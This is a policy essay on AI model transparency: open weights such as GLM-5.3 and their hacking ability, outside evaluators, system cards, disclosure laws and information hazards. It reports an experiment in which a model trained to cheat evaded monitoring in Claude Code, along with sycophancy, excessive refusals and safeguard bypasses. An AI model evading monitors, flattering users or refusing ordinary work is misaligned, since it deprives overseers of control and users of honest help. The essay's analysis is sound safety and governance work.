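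Irregular separately tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, according to Qazinform. It may have remembered the flaws in those runs instead of discovering them, so the test may overstate its skill. Memory can't fully explain its abilities, however, because Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser.

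Anthropic's main claim is fairly well supported. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models overall but came close to Mythos Preview at some dangerous tasks, and its safeguards were weak. This evidence doesn't show how much damage attackers have done with the model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders, but they don't measure whether it helps them more than it helps attackers.

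Hardware costs offer only limited protection. Tom's Hardware points out that running a modified copy of GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That will discourage someone with only a laptop, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. People can also rent the model cheaply. Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known flaws into a working attack, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took 20 minutes of human attention. Renting does give the host a chance to notice the misuse.

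### How far behind are open models?

If open models lag behind closed ones in ability, defenders can use the time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or general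 persistence. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Estimates for AI in general are similar but less precise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put it at 4 to 8 months.

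AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close on some tests before the end of August, less than five months later, and CAISI estimated its lag at about four months. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, released only weeks before GLM-5.3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to when the next dangerous open model will arrive, and defenders need to be ready for the fastest developer.

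In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In under three months, Z.ai published the weights of a model that came close to it. Repairing a reported flaw takes about two months, so an interval of four months gives defenders time for roughly two rounds of repairs.

### Do many eyes make models safer?

The July letter compares open weights to open-source software, where anybody can read the code, spot a mistake and propose a correction. The comparison works for finding faults. Anthropic and CAISI both published assessments of GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release, and Anthropic could test a modified copy only because it had the weights. Outsiders who depend on a closed service can examine only what the developer allows.

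It works much less well for repairing them. A programmer can point to the faulty line in a program, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and a bad answer doesn't reveal which weights to change. Z.ai could train a better version of GLM-5.3, but people who want the old one for its weak safeguards will keep it. Claude Fable 5 is a closed model, so when Amazon's researchers found a fault in it, Anthropic could fix it for every user at once.

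Having many people look for flaws can still make later models and other people's software safer, but that depends on somebody having time to act on what they find, as the overworked maintainers in Project Glasswing discovered.

### Are open weights inherently unsafe?

Publishing a model's weights always means losing control over it, but doesn't always cause serious harm. OpenAI had good evidence that gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had, even if experts modified it. Closed models aren't inherently safe either, since users can bypass their safeguards and their weights can leak. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, although Meta had restricted access to them.

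One strict test a developer can use is to publish weights only if the model would be acceptable with all its safeguards removed and better tools attached. On the published evidence, gpt-oss probably passed this test in 2025. Releasing GLM-5.3 is much harder to justify by this test, although Z.ai could reply that defenders also need such a model.

Prohibiting open weights in one country doesn't remove them from the others. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban would leave the world using Chinese models with weaker protections. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The market gives developers little reason to work on safeguards that users can't remove, and this money would give them one. But the plan depends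 on somebody inventing such safeguards, and money spent before then could produce more capable open models that are no harder to misuse.

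## Sharing unfinished work as a way to collaborate

A developer can get help from outsiders by showing them unfinished work, without publishing a model's weights. Their comments help most while the developer can still change the work. Comments on a finished report may improve the next report, but they come too late for the model described in the first.

### What outsiders can contribute

Outsiders need different material for each kind of help, and the developer needs some way to act on their answers.

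| What outsiders can do | What the developer must share | What lets the answer change anything |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors | The draft and the evidence behind it | Time to revise before the decision, and someone who must reply |
| Repeat tests | Prompts, scoring rules and the same version of the model | Freedom to publish a different result |
| Contribute tools | Data and systems that the tools can work with | Staff with time to try them |
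| Bring values the developer lacks | Examples of behaviour that people can judge | A known process for changing the rules |
| Hold the developer to its word | Rules and promises specific enough to break | Enough access to check, and freedom to publish |

Developers often share unfinished work without giving people an effective way to influence it. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite unease among its own expert testers, and a stranger who fills in a feedback form has even less chance of stopping a release.

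### The public's view of OpenAI's rules

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company said it wanted people to understand and discuss the practical choices in shaping a model's behaviour. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI used feedback on that draft in a later version and began pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

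A larger attempt to use public opinion, OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, followed in August 2025. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Spec. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

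OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds that the Spec matched participants' views. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, as its list of limitations suggests, random guessing would have matched participants' choices half the time. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may explain part of the agreement.

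OpenAI tried two methods for turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed. But a researcher can't read every response if the company asks a million people.

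Some proposals only clarified the Spec's wording, while others would have changed its principles. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It promised to include the adopted changes in the next version. Practical problems kept it from acting in two areas. Its reviewers considered, for instance, whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation. OpenAI also noted that people had judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance.

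These are fair reasons for caution, but they show how little power the participants had. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. It also warned that the public was less likely to change the highest-authority rules. The exercise was closer to market research than to a vote. But OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can check whether they would draw the same conclusions.

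Publishing the Spec may have done more good than the survey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point for criticising the company's approach. The Spec already discouraged flattery when GPT-4o began to flatter its users, so critics didn't have to persuade OpenAI that this was bad.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what the public would put in one. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements and turned the most widely supported ones into principles. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and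 on making AI accessible.

Anthropic then trained one model on each version. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. OpenAI's survey had only compared opinions with rules, while this experiment measured the effects of training a model on the public's principles.

The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. That is a small change for so many votes, although many of the public's other ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution.

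In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its principles, and let anyone reuse the text freely. The company consulted outside experts while writing it. The document covers general-use Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so outsiders can't use it to judge every model the company runs.

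### Rivals that test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could examine the underlying models.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. It also found some sycophancy in every model, including its own, except o3. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often but gave more false answers. Each company had accepted a different balance between caution and usefulness, and comparing the models made that choice much easier to see than either company's tests of its own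 models would have.

The exercise's effects are harder to identify. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched that August, had improved on sycophancy, false statements and resistance to misuse, but the company had already been working on all three. The clearest benefit was to people outside both companies, who could later run similar checks with Petri, a free tool Anthropic published that automates conversations like those in its tests.

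A competitor has the skill and the motive to find embarrassing faults, but it also has a reason to choose tests on which its own models do well. An exchange limits this temptation because each company knows the other is about to publish too. But such an exchange depends on goodwill between companies competing for the same customers. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

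### What system cards leave out

A system card is usually the fullest account of a new model that the public gets, but the developer decides what goes into it. Anthropic's reports can run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

One common omission concerns safeguards. A test without them measures what the model could do for someone who got past them, while a test with them measures how hard that would be. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most developers reported only one of the two:

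- OpenAI reported both for its o1 model, but had not yet done so for o3, which powered a research tool it had already launched.
- Anthropic reported tests of Claude 3 and 3.5 versions that rarely refused requests, but not whether the finished models' safeguards worked.
- Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.
- Meta said it had found no meaningful help for malicious users in Llama 3.1, with little detail.
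- DeepSeek reported no safety tests at all for its R1 model.

To show why this matters, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry questions that are harmless enough to answer but indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to make a chemical weapon might send.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it helped with |
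|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only knowledge is measured, and o1 looks as safe as Gemini if only refusals are measured, although o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. The result for GPT-4o fits what Anthropic found that summer with different tests. Bowen and colleagues used the chemistry questions only as a substitute for testing versions without safeguards, which they did not have. The models are old now, but the argument for reporting both knowledge and refusals does not depend on these particular models.

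A developer can also publish a finding where the people who need it won't see it. Ball's example is an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to cheat and ran it in Claude Code. The model tried to get around the monitoring in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% before the training. Anthropic described the techniques on its research blog, but Ball found no mention of them on the security page for Claude Code's users, which dealt with attacks by outsiders. She accepts that the experiment doesn't show that the ordinary product behaves this way, so a prominent warning might have misled people. But Anthropic asks users to check commands before approving them, and they would benefit from knowing what an evasive command looks like.

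### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. It covers 15 areas, including training data, access to the model and monitoring after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon ranked in the middle.

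Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. The researchers added new questions in 2025 and assessed several companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time. So a typical company may not have become 18 points more secretive in a year, but most companies disclosed little about their data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

DeepSeek and Meta both scored low, even though they publish their models' weights. A high score doesn't mean a model is safe. For its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, collected Anthropic's public statements about the web crawler that gathers its training data. Those statements show what the company discloses, but someone outside the company would have to check that the crawler behaves as described.

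The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies partly on information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to the institute's survey for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

### Reviewers who see the draft

Outsiders have more influence if they can read a report and its evidence before publication. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed drafts of an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own. Anthropic shared drafts with and without the passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR asked for more evidence, which Anthropic gave in writing and in conversation. According to METR (2025), this led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review.

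This is the clearest case here of unfinished work improving because an outsider saw it. METR could ask follow-up questions, and Anthropic had to answer them while METR was deciding what to write.

METR later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on using AI to automate research. After the first review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report and published an updated review that accounted for the planned changes. But the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models, so readers could not fully examine the argument themselves, even though a competent outsider had reviewed it. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

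### Protection for people who report flaws

Most people who find a fault in a model have no contract with its developer. Software companies have long had a procedure for such cases, in which the finder reports the fault privately and publishes it only after the company has had time to fix it. But testing an AI system may itself break the provider's terms of use, because a researcher has to ask for harmful output to see whether the safeguards work. The provider could close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also worry about a lawsuit.

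In 2024 more than 300 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor" to protect people who test models in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for legitimate research. Protecting accounts matters because a researcher who loses access can't finish the work, even if the company never sues.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues expanded the proposal to include a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it might concern. The centre would be particularly useful for AI because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. At present, a researcher who discovers such a trick may have to find the right person at five companies.

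Developers could fairly object that criminals would claim to be researchers. A sensible policy would therefore protect only people who stay away from other users' data, stop when they have enough evidence, and report the flaw before publishing it. A company that pays for reports can set its own conditions, which may be restrictive. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single technique that would defeat all of a model's biology safeguards, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. That helps OpenAI fix its own product, but other developers don't learn from the findings.

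### Evaluators inside the company

People who test a finished model from outside can miss faults in how the developer trained or used it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which testers cannot learn by prompting the model.

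In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, but the two companies have since acted rather differently.

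Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

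The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is stronger. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture among the information Anthropic can remove. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

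Other evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. By mid-October, METR was the only group at the top level.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it described them as pilots. The published terms allow a comparison with Anthropic's:

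| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, except on protected subjects | With staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must know before substantive talks with others | With researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What they may publish | Their own assessments, with removals in set categories | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for removals | One report, after OpenAI has asked for removals, with no results on internal-only models |

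Apollo's team will investigate four questions from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026): whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

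Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI covers its computing costs but does not otherwise pay it. Transluce's staff will study at least one internal-only model, but those results won't be public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then act on a problem, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did.

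Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, but by making the promise publicly, Altman gave critics a definite standard for judging the company.

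Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a republished CNBC report, says OpenAI disputed this and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, OpenAI's remaining employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

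Small teams can't check everything even with full access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

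Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Six people can test four claims much more thoroughly than they can inspect a whole company, but they may miss a danger that none of the claims covers. Solaiman says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can't repeat a test, the public has to trust the first team much as it used to trust the developer.

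### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but legislators have made some disclosure compulsory.

| Law | What developers must disclose about a model | When they must report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public report at release on intended uses and restrictions; the largest developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
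| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | Within 72 hours |
| The EU AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 | A public summary of the training data, and technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Without undue delay, for models that pose "systemic risk" |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties, and must also publish the safety framework they follow and explain any important changes to it. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

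In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time it goes on sale. They publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Exame reports that signatories tend to score slightly higher on the Transparency Index, though companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

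These laws are better at holding developers to their word than at bringing in outside help. A company can finish its tests, decide to launch, and publish the required report on launch day. A reader who then spots a mistake can affect only later versions or, for a hosted model, whether the company keeps it available.

California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that escapes its test environment and hurts nobody may fall outside both. The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly protect an employee who tells an embedded evaluator.

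## When disclosure does harm

Anthropic chose who could read the drafts of its 2025 risk report, and METR's comments improved the report. A published report also reaches criminals, rivals and people looking for grounds to sue, and it can help them even if it is accurate and the developer meant well.

### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, classifies these risks partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general principle, or sometimes just the news that something is possible, which is enough for a capable reader to act on. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because a warning can show someone who wants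 to do harm which of many methods is best.

A developer that reports that a certain attack works reveals information even if it keeps its code and test prompts private. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 probably gave some people the idea of misusing it, though there is evidence only that the warning drew attention, not that it led to harm.

Trying to hide information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the information may do far more good than harm.

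### Attackers and defenders

Whether disclosing a finding does more good than harm depends on who can use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what to check for both attackers and defenders.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the discovery themselves, or if they can't understand and apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A new idea mainly helps experts who were already close to it, working code helps people with less skill, and a model's weights help people who can't afford to train one.

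More conditions must hold for disclosure to help defenders than for it to help attackers. Defenders must not already know about the problem, enough of them must work on it, and an effective solution must exist and reach everyone who needs it. Publication improves security only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, which usually requires defenders to act on it first.

Publication can give attackers a technique without giving defenders a practical fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe, who discuss the case, don't say whether any burglar used the method.

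Software is usually easier to defend. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Much of the early debate about publishing AI research assumed that AI would be similar, but AI can imitate people, which lets attackers exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor private calls and deal with the false alarms.

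Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only deliberate misuse, so research that would make misuse worse might still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

The contrast has weakened since 2020 because patching no longer looks so quick. The open-source maintainers who received Project Glasswing's reports could not keep up with them, and a cheap model can now do most of the work of exploiting a known flaw. Until users install the patch, a published flaw is therefore more dangerous than it used to be.

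Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing or that most of it is already available. They would have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. This conflicts with the marginal-risk test that developers apply to open weights. The marginal-risk test is better for estimating what one publication will change, but asking about the whole field captures the combined effect of many small steps.

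### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Security researchers try to give defenders a head start through coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The finder sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maintainer can't ignore the report indefinitely.
3. The maintainer writes a patch and distributes it.
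4. The finder publishes the details, often after allowing about 45 more days for users to install the patch. If the maintainer misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway.

OpenAI borrowed from this practice when it called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to replicate GPT-2, used the same comparison to criticize the company, pointing out that the delay for a software flaw is often only about a month. The comparison doesn't fit well, because a software maintainer uses the delay to write a patch, and no patch could stop people from believing a fluent article. At most, OpenAI could offer time to build detectors, and those were unreliable.

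Private reporting works well for a flaw in a hosted model because the developer can protect every user at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic's new classifier blocked only one route to the dangerous ability, whereas a good software patch removes the fault, so someone who reads a full account of the technique may find a variation that still works.

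The deadline is harder to apply to AI models. It works when a competent maintainer can fix the flaw in time, but developers don't yet know how to fix some flaws in models. If the finder publishes everything after 90 days, attackers may learn of a flaw that nobody can fix. Without a deadline, though, the developer could keep it quiet for years. As a reasonable compromise, the finder could announce at the deadline which models have the flaw and how serious it is, but withhold the prompts that exploit it.

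If the model has open weights, a detailed account of the flaw stays useful to attackers as long as anyone keeps an old copy. For harms like the fake telephone call, the finder has no single maintainer to notify and would have to warn banks, telephone companies and everyone who might answer the phone.

### Rivals and the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers another danger, that openness could help rivals catch up. He reaches different conclusions for the near term and the long term.

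In the near term Bostrom favours almost any increase in openness, because more people can use existing techniques at little extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period the effects are less certain. A company that can't keep its discoveries to itself may spend less on research, but open research avoids duplicated work and attracts talented people who want to publish. His best guess is that one developer becoming more open would speed up progress, while a rule forcing everyone to be open might speed it up or slow it down.

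He worries most about the period when developers are close to building superintelligent AI. If they all have the same algorithms, the leader will have only a small lead. Suppose the leader needs six more months to build and test the controls after the rest of the system works. With a lead of a year, it can finish that work and still be ahead, but with a lead of two months it must either skip the work or let a rival overtake it. It has the same problem if the safe version of the system runs more slowly than the unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without adequate controls.

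Openness also has long-term advantages, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI and lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom suspects that safety gains more from outside help than capability does, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

The balance between these effects depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe, and therefore about keeping the leader able to pause.

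Bostrom thinks developers should share their safety techniques, risk analyses, goals and how they govern themselves. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race between developers. He is most worried about sharing code and scientific insights late in that race. A developer could publish these freely now and stop later, but then its early openness would not be a credible promise to share the eventual benefits.

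This argument is theoretical, and Bostrom gives no example of an AI developer that lost the chance to pause because it had been too open. Rivals do pick up published methods, as other participants did when OpenAI's long-running model posted its work on a public task. That led to better contest entries, but it does not show that disclosure made anyone cut corners on safety.

### Published tests, early drafts and candid companies

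A developer that publishes a safety test lets others repeat it, but also train their models to pass it. A model can then get a high score without becoming safer in situations the test doesn't cover. The researchers who built GROVER, a generator and detector of fake news, showed how this can happen when they used the detector to filter GROVER's own articles. The articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

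The experiment shows why a developer might publish its method and some examples but keep other questions secret. OpenAI did something similar in its own testing when it kept one attacker's prompts out of GPT-6 Astra's training. The experiment doesn't show that any AI company has cheated on a published safety test.

Publishing a draft too early can turn a poor idea into a standard, because other companies copy it and its authors become reluctant to change something that so many people use. In the closest documented case, Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers on both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their ideas from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued for openness whether or not he thought the models were dangerous. He first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his team published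 its own model, he said that they were dangerous, but that this was a reason for openness, as in information security.

The rules developers have written for their own models show less sign of this problem. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since the first draft, and Anthropic replaced its constitution with a much longer one. A published draft does less harm if it has a version number and a review date.

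A company that reports its failures can also harm itself, because it gives critics and plaintiffs evidence that a silent competitor keeps private. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is a poor example of a company being punished for candour. OpenAI complained of being singled out, but the state accuses it of not disclosing most of its incidents to the public.

The evidence about individuals is better. Bostrom cites Meade and Stasavage's 2008 study of the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. After the Federal Reserve decided to publish detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings, members seemed less willing to voice dissent, and the quality of debate appeared to fall. An AI company could have the same problem if it published every internal argument about a launch. It can avoid much of this by publishing its evidence and final reasoning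 but keeping the discussion private. Compulsory reporting also helps, since silent companies then have to report the same failures as candid ones.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, and if any of them publishes, the others can't undo it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%.

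*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone involved is acting for the common good. In its model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and tends to overestimate the value more in larger groups.

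Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't.

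A majority vote would greatly reduce the risk:

| Developers who could publish | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent. Real developers read the same papers and hire from the same small group of experts, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they always did, the curse would be weaker but voting would not help, because the risk would be 10% in every row of the table, with or without a vote.

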